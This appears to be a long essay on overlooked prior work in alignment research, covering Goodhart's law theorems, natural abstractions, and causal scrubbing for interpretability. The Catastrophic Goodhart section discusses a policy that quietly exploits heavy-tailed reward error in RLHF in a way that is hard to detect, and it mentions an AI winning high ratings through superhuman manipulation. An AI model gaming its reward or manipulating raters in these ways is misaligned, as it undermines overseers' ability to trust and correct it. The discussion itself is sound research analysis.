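Academics duplicate each other's work too. In *The optimizer's curse*, Andrew Gelman (2026) recalls that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu published a paper in 2007 that overlapped heavily with one Smith and Winkler had published the year before, though neither group knew of the other's work. Gelman considers Smith and Winkler's paper better, and partly blames the "dry-as-dust" title of his own, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", for the fact that it has been cited only three times. He wrote the post after a reader sent him an introduction to the curse by a pseudonymous writer, titotal. Gelman found no new technical material in it but praised its plain explanation from first principles and its discussion of policy.

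Smith and Winkler's paper also contained an error, which they later corrected (Smith and Winkler 2007). A faulty simulation had understated the curse whenever the options differ in true value. With a separation of 1 between those values, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. Tim Nieman, who worked at a consulting firm, spotted the problem.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (May 2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa took up the question Yudkowsky had left open of what happens in the model U = V + X if the error isn't normal. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

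Suppose a score is the sum of true value V and error X, and the total is 6. If both are standard normal, an even split of 3 and 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as 6 and 0, so a high score usually reflects a fair amount of real value. If both have densities proportional to e^(−√|*x*|), a split of 6 and 0 is nearly three times as likely as 3 and 3, and for a total of 100, a split of 100 and 0 is about 60 times as likely as 50 and 50. High scores then come almost entirely from either value or error, and they come from error if it has the heavier tail.

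The proof is in a second post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. It needs three conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent draws of X is very large, this is almost always because one of them is very large.
- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor. Formally, *t*^*p* · Pr(V > *t*)/Pr(X > *t*) goes to zero for some *p* > 1.

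Then E[V | U ≥ *t*] approaches E[V] as *t* grows. The expected true value may rise at first, but any gain shrinks to zero as selection on the proxy becomes extreme. If instead the tail of X is thinner than any exponential (as in a normal distribution) and V has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

One reader objected to the word "catastrophic", since ending up where you started isn't very bad. The authors replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", a machine learning term for a model losing an old skill while it learns a new one, and kept the name. The reader had a point, because most people who see the title will think of a different kind of catastrophe. A reviewer on the forum welcomed the actual mathematics but thought independence was implausible, because an AI's research proposal might win a high rating through superhuman manipulation, which would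 not behave like random noise. Thomas and Kwa had called independence a "really strong" assumption in the post itself, so the reviewer was questioning the post's relevance rather than its honesty.

They next turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to score well on a reward learned from people's ratings. A penalty, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, discourages the model from straying too far from its original behavior. The KL divergence is Σ P log(P/Q), where Q is the original distribution of outputs and P the new one. The post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* came out in May 2024, and the full paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), appeared at NeurIPS that year.

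"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some new policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as close to zero as you like. Raising the combined probability of all outputs with a reward above some large *t* to *c*/*t* adds at least about *c* to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most roughly (*c*/*t*) · log(1/Pr(reward > *t*)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence approaches zero as *t* increases. If true value has a light tail, a policy this close to the original can't be much better than the original. Unlike the 2023 theorem, this one doesn't assume that error and value are independent.

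Such a policy would behave normally almost all the time and very rarely produce something with an enormous reward. The authors first wrote that it could be "impossible" to tell from its actions whether it was exploiting an error. After a reader pointed out that such large rewards should be easy to catch during training, the authors changed the word to "difficult".

Experiments by Kwa and colleagues gave no sign that this happens in current systems. They had one reward model score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for inputs with extremely high rewards and found none whose reward outweighed its KL penalty. Other researchers had already shown that training too hard against a small reward model lowers the true quality of the output. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on quality, a possibility their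 critics on the forum had emphasized. The theorem is therefore a warning about future reward functions and doesn't explain the failures measured so far.

A later comment under the 2023 post cites a possible fix by Cassidy Laidlaw, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Laidlaw replaced KL with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily. Bounding this divergence limits how much the average error can grow, if the error has finite variance under the original model. The commenter expected the fix to have limited practical use, because the new model could never become vastly more likely than the old one to reach any particular state.

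### An older theorem about outliers

Thomas and Kwa relied on a textbook on heavy-tailed distributions by Foss, Korshunov and Zachary for their proof, and wrote that they hadn't seen their results elsewhere. Bayesian statisticians, however, had long been asking nearly the same question under another name. They wanted to know how far to believe a measurement so extreme that it conflicts with everything you expected.

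Bruno de Finetti described in 1961 how a Bayesian can end up ignoring an outlier. According to *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013), Dawid then gave conditions in 1973 under which the expected value after an extreme observation returns to what it was before. For example, if the true value V is standard normal and the error follows a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, the expected true value is about 0.2 after a score of 10 and about 0.02 after a score of 100. With standard normal errors, it would be 5 and 50. O'Hagan and Pericchi review the later literature in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, from a single observation of one quantity up to models with many.

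Dawid's result concerns an exact observation, U = *u*, while the forum theorem concerns every score above a threshold. But the expected value above a threshold is a weighted average of the expected values at each exact score, so if those all approach E[V], the average does too. The central claim of the 2023 theorem therefore follows directly wherever Dawid's conditions hold. Thomas and Kwa did not have to assume that the error has a density, so their version isn't merely a special case of Dawid's. Still, they had rediscovered the core of his result fifty years later, despite having looked for prior work in the neighboring field.

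The KL theorem is also related to a formula by Donsker and Varadhan from the 1970s. The formula implies that the best achievable value of average reward minus β times KL is β log E[e^(U/β)], where U is the reward and the expectation is taken under the original model. For a heavy-tailed reward, this value is infinite however large the penalty β is. The application to RLHF, the explicit policy and the tests on reward models were new.

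One forum reader was pleased that the 2023 posts connected with a normal academic field. But the paper cites neither Dawid nor Smith and Winkler, so its anonymous reviewers didn't get those citations added either.

The paper also repeats a mathematical error from the forum. A comment under the 2023 post gives an example in which light-tailed, unbiased errors still undermine selection. The true value V is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The commenter wrote "I think" the expected true value approaches zero under extreme selection, and the paper repeats the claim without the hedge. The limit is actually 1. Among the options with noisy scores, those with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass a high threshold, and this advantage grows as the threshold rises. The example still makes its point, since the true value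 stops improving.

### Incentives and incomplete contracts

Garrabrant linked to no economics of incentives, and here the rediscovery charge has more force. In a *principal-agent* model, a principal (an employer, say) pays an agent whose effort the principal can't fully observe. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom extended this to several tasks in 1991. A teacher can spend effort on test results, which the school can measure, and on pupils' curiosity, which it can't. Write B₁ and B₂ for the value of a little more effort on tests and on curiosity. The best bonus for test results is then proportional to

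B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂,

where C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of work on tests raises the marginal cost of working on curiosity, and C₂₂ is how much an extra unit of work on curiosity raises it. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂ and curiosity is worth twice as much as test results, the best bonus is zero and the school should pay a flat salary.

The tests here may be perfectly accurate, and the teacher never cheats. The harm occurs because the teacher puts less effort into whatever the school doesn't measure. Garrabrant's adversarial type partly covers this problem, since he describes an agent with a different goal competing for the same resources. His post suggests keeping the proxy secret or making it very simple. Holmström and Milgrom show when to weaken the incentive instead, and citing them would have given his readers a remedy that the post lacks.

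In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield drew openly on economics in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, which compares an AI's reward function to a contract that can't specify what to do in every situation. Economists had studied such contracts for decades, and the paper reviews their results for alignment researchers. It adds a point from legal scholarship, that law and shared norms fill in a contract's missing terms. An employee told to carry boxes across a room will therefore walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has nothing comparable to fill in what its reward leaves out, so the paper proposes research on building AI that can draw on those norms. It applies existing work to alignment and adds a new research question, and it clearly distinguishes the two.

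Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang later developed a formal model close to the multitask one. In it, people care about several features of the world, resources are limited, and the proxy omits some of those features. An optimizer then sacrifices the omitted features, though people can avoid the worst outcomes by updating the proxy as they go. A reader who summarized the paper in the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found the sacrifice of omitted features unsurprising. The model assumes that improving one feature always makes another worse, so it excludes pure gains in efficiency, such as sleeping in your bed instead of on the floor.

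## Information theory and machine learning: the natural abstractions posts

Wentworth's post about committees is a small part of his forum writing. Since about 2020 he has used LessWrong to develop a theory, with his own theorems, of why different minds might form the same concepts. He published it in a long series of posts that build on one another, and he stated most of the definitions and proofs informally. Overstatement is therefore a more pressing objection here than neglect of prior work, though several older fields had worked on closely related ideas.

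### The hypothesis

Wentworth uses *abstraction* to mean a summary that drops most of the detail about something and keeps what is needed for prediction. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair. Different observers of a spinning gear may track its speed, mass or temperature, but none tracks the jitter of a single atom. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that there is a fairly small set of good summaries of the world, and that humans, AI systems and many other minds learn to use them.

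If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, alignment gets easier, because an AI would have internal versions of many human concepts and researchers could look for them. Otherwise, the AI may have nothing inside it that corresponds to what people care about.

Wentworth also proposed a mathematical description in which natural abstractions depend only on *redundant* information, meaning information that can be recovered from many separate places. Any small patch of the gear reveals its speed, but a distant patch doesn't reveal the velocity of a single atom. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* turns this into a procedure and illustrates it with genomes. The procedure discards one genome, generates a replacement that fits the remaining ones, and repeats this many times with genomes picked at random. The stretches that all the genomes share remain, while the quirks of individual genomes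 disappear.

### The Telephone theorem

The first of his two best-known theorems, the Telephone theorem, is named after the children's game. Let M₁ → M₂ → M₃ → … be a Markov chain, meaning that each message depends on earlier ones only through the message just before it. The theorem is that P(M₁ | Mₙ), the distribution of the first message given the *n*th, converges as *n* grows.

The proof uses the *mutual information* between M₁ and Mₙ, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It can't rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough along, one more step loses almost no information about M₁, so neighboring messages must support almost the same conclusions about it.

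Suppose players pass on a "yes" or "no" and each gets it wrong 10% of the time. After ten handovers, the answer matches the original 55% of the time, and with more handovers that rate approaches 50%, which is chance. If nobody makes mistakes, the answer never changes. Wentworth summed this up by saying that in the long run information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, and that only exact constraints can conserve it perfectly.

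This is easy to misread, because a message can survive a long chain of handovers even if none of them is exact. If the error rate is 10% at the first handover, 1% at the second, 0.1% at the third and so on, a player any distance down the chain still has the right answer at least 89% of the time. Wentworth's original post covered such cases, but a later summary he wrote left them out.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much information survives. It still holds if every player repeats a whole novel word for word, in which case the summary at the far end is the entire novel.

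### The generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

However many measurements one takes from a normal distribution, their number, their sum and the sum of their squares contain everything the data can reveal about its mean and variance. Most families of distributions allow no such shortcut. The classical Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, from the 1930s, shows that under some regularity conditions a summary can stay the same length as independent data pile up only if the distribution belongs to an *exponential family*, meaning that it has the form

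P(*x* | θ) = *h*(*x*) · exp(η(θ) · *T*(*x*)) / *Z*(θ),

where θ stands for the unknown parameters, *T*(*x*) is the summary and *Z*(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Wentworth's version drops the assumption of independence and allows the variables to influence one another, as long as each has direct links to only a few others. If a short summary still captures all the information in the data about θ, all but a small number of the variables follow the exponential form.

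He wanted this result because it might let a program find abstractions in real data, and researchers could then test the hypothesis. A chair divided into 100 patches of wood, each with ten possible states, has 10¹⁰⁰ joint states, so nobody can write down their distribution. The distribution would be far easier to handle if it belonged to an exponential family once the abstraction was known.

### The 2023 review

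In March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of this work. It splits the hypothesis into nine smaller claims and gives full proofs of both theorems, except for some regularity conditions in the second. Both theorems had been public for about a year and a half without anyone writing out complete proofs.

Wentworth's sketches of these two proofs were fairly detailed, and they held up. He had also hoped to connect the second theorem to redundant information, and he mentioned a proof of this in a 2022 update on his plans. But he told the reviewers privately that the proof was wrong and that he was 80% sure the statement itself was false. An anonymous referee working only from the posts would not have known this.

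Chan and colleagues also objected to Wentworth calling one of his main claims "basically proven". The claim was that in most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can represent the information that matters far away. Wentworth noted in the same passage that he hadn't yet addressed the summary's dimension, but the claim was that this dimension is low, as the novel in the telephone game shows. The theorems also didn't imply that different minds learn the same abstractions, or that abstractions come in separate units like "speed" and "temperature" instead of blending into one another.

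The review's section on related work connects the theory to several older fields:

- **The information bottleneck.** This method compresses a variable X into a shorter T while keeping what helps to predict a third variable Y. A common form minimizes I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y), where I is mutual information and β sets how much prediction matters. A variant that minimizes the entropy of T comes close to Wentworth's aim.
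- **Gibbs sampling.** Statisticians redraw one variable at a time, given all the others, to sample from complicated distributions. Wentworth's genome procedure is almost the same thing. Statisticians want the process to forget its starting point quickly, and he is interested in what it never forgets.
- **Partial information decomposition.** This field divides what two sources reveal about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Researchers listed properties that a measure of redundancy ought to have, and then it turned out that no measure can have them all.
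- **Universality in neural networks.** Machine learning researchers had been testing for years whether separately trained networks learn the same features, with mixed results. A 2015 paper found features that appeared in one network and not in others. In 2023 Chan and two co-authors found that networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations.

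Wentworth had acknowledged the link to this family of sampling methods himself. He told the reviewers that partial information decomposition was no use to him because it deals with small systems, and he expected a good definition of redundancy only for large ones. The reviewers didn't identify any earlier proof of his theorems, but they complained that he engaged little with existing work, which left readers to work out for themselves what was new.

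The last omission on the list was probably the most damaging. Wentworth had called his hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, yet almost two years after announcing a project to test it, he had published no major experiments, while others were publishing evidence on a closely related question. A commenter on the review pointed out another gap that the reviewers had also missed. If all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, one would expect the theory to draw on learning theory, which studies what can be learned from limited data and computing power.

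### Two particles, described twice

The review's most interesting technical objection is that Wentworth's definitions depend on which variables one uses to describe a system. Its example is two particles on a line, either both at positive positions or both at negative ones.

Suppose the two particles are both near +10 or both near −10, with equal probability, and each position has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. You can tell from either position which side the pair is on, so the two positions share one bit of information. Wentworth's procedure preserves this bit because it replaces the first position with a new one drawn conditional on the second, which lands on the same side.

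We can also describe the same particles by their center of mass, *c* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, and their separation, *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Physicists routinely use both descriptions. The side cancels out of *d*, which contains only the difference of the two errors. The sum and difference of two independent normal errors with equal variance are independent, so *c* and *d* share no information. If we discard *c* and draw a new one that fits *d*, the pair ends up on the other side half the time. We can still read the side from *c*, but it is no longer redundant, so it no longer qualifies as a natural abstraction.

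Wentworth rejected this objection, replying that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into parts, and that variables mixing the states of distant places make little sense. He said the theory doesn't depend on how each part is described internally. One reviewer answered that the center of mass is a reasonable variable even for many particles, and that many small local changes of description over overlapping regions can add up to one that isn't local. Locality is a sensible place to look for an answer, but it was an extra premise that nobody had yet worked into the theorems.

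### Truth-seeking and defensibility

He conceded much of the rest in the comments. The reviewers had complained that the theorems concern infinite distances, whereas a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away and not to someone in another galaxy. They had also complained that information theory ignores how a mind encodes what it knows. A well-encrypted message, for example, contains all the information in the original, but nobody can extract it in practice without the key. He agreed completely with both complaints and said the second problem had been his main work for the past month. He wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time and made too strong a claim" when he said "basically proven". Intuitions from physics had led him to treat exact constraints as more or less implying low dimension, and he now thought this was arguably not true in general.

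However, he defended his informal style, saying he added formality only when it was the right formality. He expected the final theory to deal with finite approximations, did not yet know how to handle them, and saw little point in polishing proofs about a setting he meant to abandon. He also thought that academic incentives push people to make their work much more defensible than is best for finding the truth. Academics add ad hoc assumptions to turn a sketch into a full proof, even when the assumptions fit reality badly, and they run bulletproof experiments where quicker ones would teach them more. He granted that defensibility has some value for finding the truth, but he wanted to find the right pieces quickly and could worry about defensible proofs once he had them all.

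The reviewer who answered Wentworth agreed about the incentives, and admitted adding things to papers purely to make them easier to defend. They still thought more precision would get him to true and useful results *faster*. They thought a researcher can be precise without drifting toward the wrong questions, and can also make the opposite mistake of thinking about important problems for years without producing anything other people can use. They also hadn't realized that Wentworth regarded his results as provisional, because his posts had suggested that much of the theory was finished.

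This last point is the strongest against him, because his defense works only if readers know which results are placeholders. The review also argues for precision on the grounds that a critic can refute an exact claim with a single counterexample but has to refute a vague one in every possible reading. Wentworth replied point by point but did not address the complaint about existing literature.

Another possible defense is that researchers can divide the labor, so that some have ideas and others formalize them, test them and connect them to older work. Wentworth had argued for this, and in one post he skipped the technical subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". The reviewers liked the idea in principle and cited the invention of the transistor as a case where it worked. But they thought researchers can't rely on it unless someone is doing the other jobs, and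 for a year and a half nobody had been.

Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work as insiders. They met him to check their understanding, sent him a draft, and thanked him for his openness. Lang did his part in SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers where Wentworth was once a mentor. They wrote the review partly because newcomers to the field seemed to overestimate Wentworth's progress. In a later assessment, one of the three stood by the criticisms but regretted not making it clearer that Wentworth's writing was "wildly more optimistic" than the reviewers' own views. The same reviewer was unsure whether the review had had much impact, since people were discussing natural abstractions less by then.

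### Soares's criticism

Twelve days after the review, Nate Soares of MIRI published a harsher one. He too was a sympathetic reader, since he shared Wentworth's goal and had come up with a similar idea independently some years before. He had questioned Wentworth about the theory during about 36 hours of delayed travel, and found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely.

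Soares's main example was Wentworth's theorem about redundant information. Soares kept building counterexamples until he learned that the theorem requires infinitely many variables. He then found a case in which the infinite result was not even the limit of the finite ones. Physicists often use equations that work for finite systems and fail at infinity, and Soares did not object to that. Wentworth's theorem, however, holds at infinity and has no useful finite version. This matters because Wentworth hoped it would explain concepts like "window", and there are only finitely many windows.

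Soares also reported talking Wentworth out of an error during their conversation. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market has no cycles in its preferences yet can pass up certain gains. Soares replied that two capable traders would accept a pair of trades that they would refuse one at a time, the kind of bargain that Wentworth and Lorell later used to argue against committees of subagents.

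More generally, Soares wanted readers to be able to trust an alignment researcher who writes that a theorem shows something. They should be able to trace the English sentence back to the mathematics, and he often couldn't. He allowed that he might have misread Wentworth. A commenter who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two didn't feel misled at all, because Wentworth had always described the mathematics as tentative. But the commenter acknowledged that much of this impression came from conversation, and people who knew only the posts had less evidence of Wentworth's uncertainty. Wentworth replied that he had talked with Soares when his confidence in the mathematics was at a peak, and that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be. Wentworth doubted that this explained the whole difference in perception.

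Those talks took place more than a year before Soares published, so at least two people knew about the infinity problem well before most readers could have heard of it.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell then rebuilt the theory around conditions that apply to finitely many variables and tolerate small errors. A *latent variable* is something a mind infers to explain what it observes. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagined two agents that predict their surroundings identically but explain what they observe with different latent variables. They asked when one agent can be sure of translating its variables into the other's.

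Their answer uses two conditions. Write Λ for the latent variable, and X₁ and X₂ for two parts of the world.

- **Mediation.** Once one knows Λ, X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone reveals as much about Λ as both parts together.

The side in the particle example satisfies both. Given the side, the two positions are independent, and either position gives the side away.

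In the exact case, suppose one agent's variable Λ′ can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, and the other agent's variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Λ did not determine Λ′, X₁ and X₂ would still share information about Λ′ once Λ was known, and Λ would not mediate. So Λ determines Λ′. In the particle example, any variable that fully explains why the two particles stay together must also determine the side.

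The September 2025 version of *Natural Latents* describes the conditions as necessary and sufficient for guaranteed translation. This is a much cleaner result than the Telephone theorem, and it partly answers the complaint about infinite limits. But it assumes that the agents agree in their predictions, and whether humans and AI systems do is a large part of what one would like to know. It also guarantees only that a translation exists. The agents still have to work out which words refer to which parts of the world, and the conversion may be hard to compute, so the problem of the encrypted message remains.

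The exact case also has precedents in information theory. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner defined the *common information* of two variables using the part that one can compute from either alone. Two years later Aaron Wyner defined a rival measure using variables that make the two conditionally independent. An exact natural latent exists precisely when these two measures agree. The posts added the use of such variables for translation between agents, and tried to make the results hold under small errors.

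Sam Eisenstat's "Condensation" is a related theory of concepts. It starts from the question of how to divide information among latent variables so that one can answer questions about part of the world without consulting all the information. A LessWrong summary of how it relates to natural latents had appeared by March 2026, and Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* now links to it.

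### A proof that failed

A natural latent is *deterministic* if the observations determine its value, and *stochastic* if some uncertainty remains even given all the observations. For example, the side that the two particles are on, combined with the result of an independent coin toss, is a stochastic natural latent. Deleting the coin toss leaves a deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured more generally that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, a deterministic one exists with errors of comparable size. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

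On 21 August they published a key step themselves, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. It concerns a latent variable whose two redundancy errors, measured by KL divergence, are at most ε. Drawing a new value of the latent from its distribution given X₂ alone makes one of the errors zero, and according to the theorem, the other is then at most 9ε.

The proof began by mixing the latent with a constant. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it seemed enough to consider very small errors. For these, the proof replaced the KL divergence with an ordinary squared distance. Three steps, each of length at most √(ε/2), connected the two distributions, so they were at most 3√(ε/2) apart. Squaring and doubling this distance gives 9ε.

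The full conjecture followed a day later in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which closed the bounty. Wentworth and Lorell expected nearly all their later work on the subject to build on it. Commenters congratulated them, and the post received 127 karma.

Jeremy Gillen commented on the first post that the shrinking step felt "like magic" and made him "kinda suspicious", though everything else made sense to him. He and Alfred Harwood were studying the proofs for a project with the research group Dovetail and hoped to improve the bound. They report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it.

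The squared distance is a good substitute for KL divergence only when the two probabilities are close in ratio. Shrinking 4% and 1% a thousandfold makes them almost equal, at 0.004% and 0.001%, but one is still four times the other. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it so that the factor had no upper limit.

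They reported the flaw in mid-October, about eight weeks after publication. That is faster than a typical journal decision, but it depended on two people happening to choose this proof to practice on. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar counterexamples in their own computer searches and dismissed them as rounding errors. Gillen also suspected rounding errors at first and spent a full day looking for the bug.

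The authors quickly posted a series of public updates under the original theorem. At first they doubted that the flaw was fatal, but by the third update they were more than 80% sure that it was "fundamental and fatal" for a large part of their theory. The larger post now opens with a notice that one of its steps was invalid. On 31 October Lorell published a proof that resampling does work if one measures errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, though he said he wasn't sure this was the right measure.

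The episode mostly supports the reviewers in the earlier argument about precision. The false theorem contained a definite number, 9, so a computer could search for cases that exceeded it. Wentworth's earlier posts seldom made claims that critics could test so easily. The episode also gives Wentworth's side some support, because the problem came from a formal choice, the use of KL divergence, that may have been wrong.

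Gillen and Harwood kept trying to prove the conjecture themselves. In January 2026 they reported that in all their searches the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one, and that they almost had a proof for one simple family of cases. They had no good leads for a general proof. One idea was to show that the best stochastic latent's error is always at least a fixed fraction of the smallest of three standard quantities: the information X₁ and X₂ share, and the uncertainty that remains about each given the other. A commenter ruled this out with two strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but all three quantities are large.

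A complete proof of the conjecture appeared on 11 August 2026, almost a year after the failed proof. It bounds the sum of the errors, but a commenter showed that if the deterministic latent must also mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, its other errors can be larger by any factor.

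## Interpretability: causal scrubbing and the charge of reinvention

Lawrence Chan and his co-reviewers complained that Wentworth engaged too little with existing work, but Chan had made a similar omission three months earlier. In December 2022, he and seven colleagues at Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, published *Causal Scrubbing* on the Alignment Forum. The post proposes a way to test explanations of what happens inside neural networks. Its section on related work doesn't mention researchers at Stanford, who had been publishing on a similar test since 2020.

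### How causal scrubbing works

An *activation* is what one part of a network outputs for a given input. Redwood's example is a small network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D outputs yes if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C don't affect the answer.

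Suppose the network is processing 5, 6, 7. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should do no harm:

- A's activation can come from a run on 8, 0, 4, because 8 is also greater than 3.
- B's activation can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3.
- C's activation can come from any input at all.

The algorithm works backward from the output. For each part, it randomly picks a replacement from all the inputs the hypothesis allows, and it makes all the replacements in the same run. Researchers then compare the average performance over many runs with that of the unmodified network. The more performance is preserved, the better the hypothesis accounts for the behavior.

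Earlier researchers had often set an activation to zero or to its average instead. Redwood objected that this tests a different claim, because later parts of the network may depend on C's output having its usual size and spread, even if it contains nothing relevant to the question. An activation taken from a random input keeps those properties and loses only its connection to the right answer.

The researchers scored hypotheses on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with randomly shuffled labels. They first tried causal scrubbing on a small model that judges whether parentheses balance, which they had already interpreted less systematically. Two partial versions of their explanation recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and the full version recovered 72%.

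"Causal Scrubbing" then tests *induction heads*, components that help a language model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text has just reached "A" again, they predict "B". A simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. A revised account, which let the heads match three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one and added some further pathways, recovered 86%.

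A few months later, one of the authors wrote in the comments that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret such percentages. A score of 95% would have suggested a basically correct explanation, but with lower scores they couldn't tell whether an explanation was nearly good enough or "so wrong as to be basically useless". The post had also warned that if two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a part detects.

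### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues did the Stanford work. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, they used an early version in 2020 to study how language models handle negation and relations between word meanings. In 2021 and 2022 they developed the theory, building on Beckers and Halpern's 2019 account of when one causal model faithfully simplifies another.

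Let L be the network, H the simpler explanation, and τ a translation from the network's activations into the terms of the explanation. A researcher can make a change *i* in the network, let its effects play out, and translate the result. Or the researcher can translate the change first and make it in the explanation. H is a *causal abstraction* of L if both routes always end in the same place:

τ(F_L(*i*)) = F_H(τ(*i*)),

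where F_L and F_H give the state of each system after the change.

Geiger's practical test doesn't require writing down τ. The network from Redwood's example answers no on 1, 2, 9 because both checks fail. The researcher then replaces A's activation with the one from a run on 8, 0, 4. If the explanation is right, the answer should flip to yes, and the researcher looks at whether it does. Geiger calls this swap an *interchange intervention* and scores the explanation by the share of swaps after which it gives the same answer as the network.

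Causal scrubbing would never make that swap, because doing so would change what A is supposed to represent. Redwood tests only whether supposedly harmless changes are harmless, while Geiger also tests whether other changes have the effect the explanation predicts.

### What was shared and what was new

A reader commented under Redwood's post that the method seemed very similar to the Stanford work. Someone replied that it was "a pretty different algorithm" for a related problem. Another commenter thought the methods were also very similar, since both groups write an explanation as a small graph mapped onto the network, use it to predict the effects of swapping activations, and then carry out the swaps. This commenter also listed four differences, and another reader noted that a January 2023 paper from Geiger's group had removed three of them.

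The commenter later decided that parts of the list were wrong and helped write a proper comparison. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) found that causal scrubbing and causal abstractions each accept some explanations that the other rejects. The comparison was not independent, because Jenner and Chan had reviewed Wentworth's theory together and Garriga-Alonso had co-written the causal scrubbing post, but Geiger did give feedback on it.

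One of their examples shows how making many swaps at once, as Redwood insists on doing, can expose a false explanation. A network decides whether a number lies between 5 and 10 by doing the whole calculation five times and taking a majority vote. Under the false explanation, two of the copies check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, one checks both, and the network answers yes if at least four copies succeed. Changing a single copy never changes the network's answer, as the false explanation predicts. Geiger's early papers allowed only one swap at a time, so their test would have accepted the false explanation.

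Causal scrubbing rejects the explanation. Suppose the inputs are 1, 7 and 18, so the real network outputs yes a third of the time. When the input is 7, the explanation allows the "at least 5" copies to take their activations from 18 and the "at most 10" copies to take theirs from 1. Four copies then each have an even chance of outputting no, so the majority output is yes 11 times in 16. The overall rate of yes falls from 1/3 to 11/48, or about 23%. Later versions of Geiger's method allow several swaps and also detect the error.

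Redwood's method can also be too lenient. If an explanation claims that every part of the network carries the entire input, the method allows no replacements. Nothing changes, so the explanation gets a perfect score however the network really works, though Geiger's test can reject it.

Causal scrubbing's most distinctive feature is that it treats every path through the network separately. If one part feeds two others, each of those two can receive the first part's activation computed from a different input. This mixes more inputs than ordinary swaps can, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Jenner regarded the particular combinations each group chose as largely historical accidents.

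So causal scrubbing was a new algorithm built on a shared idea. When a commenter raised the overlap again in another thread, one author replied that the team had been "quite familiar" with Geiger's papers, considered them importantly different, and had apparently forgotten to cite them. The omission mainly affected readers, who had to work out the relationship for themselves in the comments. It remained after feedback from at least eight named people, including Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, who appear below as critics or advisers.

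Geiger et al. (2025) gave the fullest academic treatment. They generalized the theory of causal abstraction and used it as a common language to describe causal scrubbing, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and many other methods. They submitted the paper to JMLR in January 2023, and it came out in May 2025, almost two years after the forum comparison.

Redwood had stopped working on interpretability by then. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote in a later review that the metric was still the most reasonable one by a large margin, and that the main contribution was negative results about interpretability. Those results persuaded Redwood to stop within months. He thought few people had followed up because the method makes their explanations look bad, and he thought the explanations deserved it. A commenter replied that people had used the method with decent success on very small models.

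### Casper's list

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made the wider charge in February 2023 in his "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence" on the Alignment Forum, arguing that interpretability researchers in the safety community had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of work. He had often heard people in that community advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much. Of the 21 subsections on methods in a survey he had co-written, only four drew substantially on the community's work.

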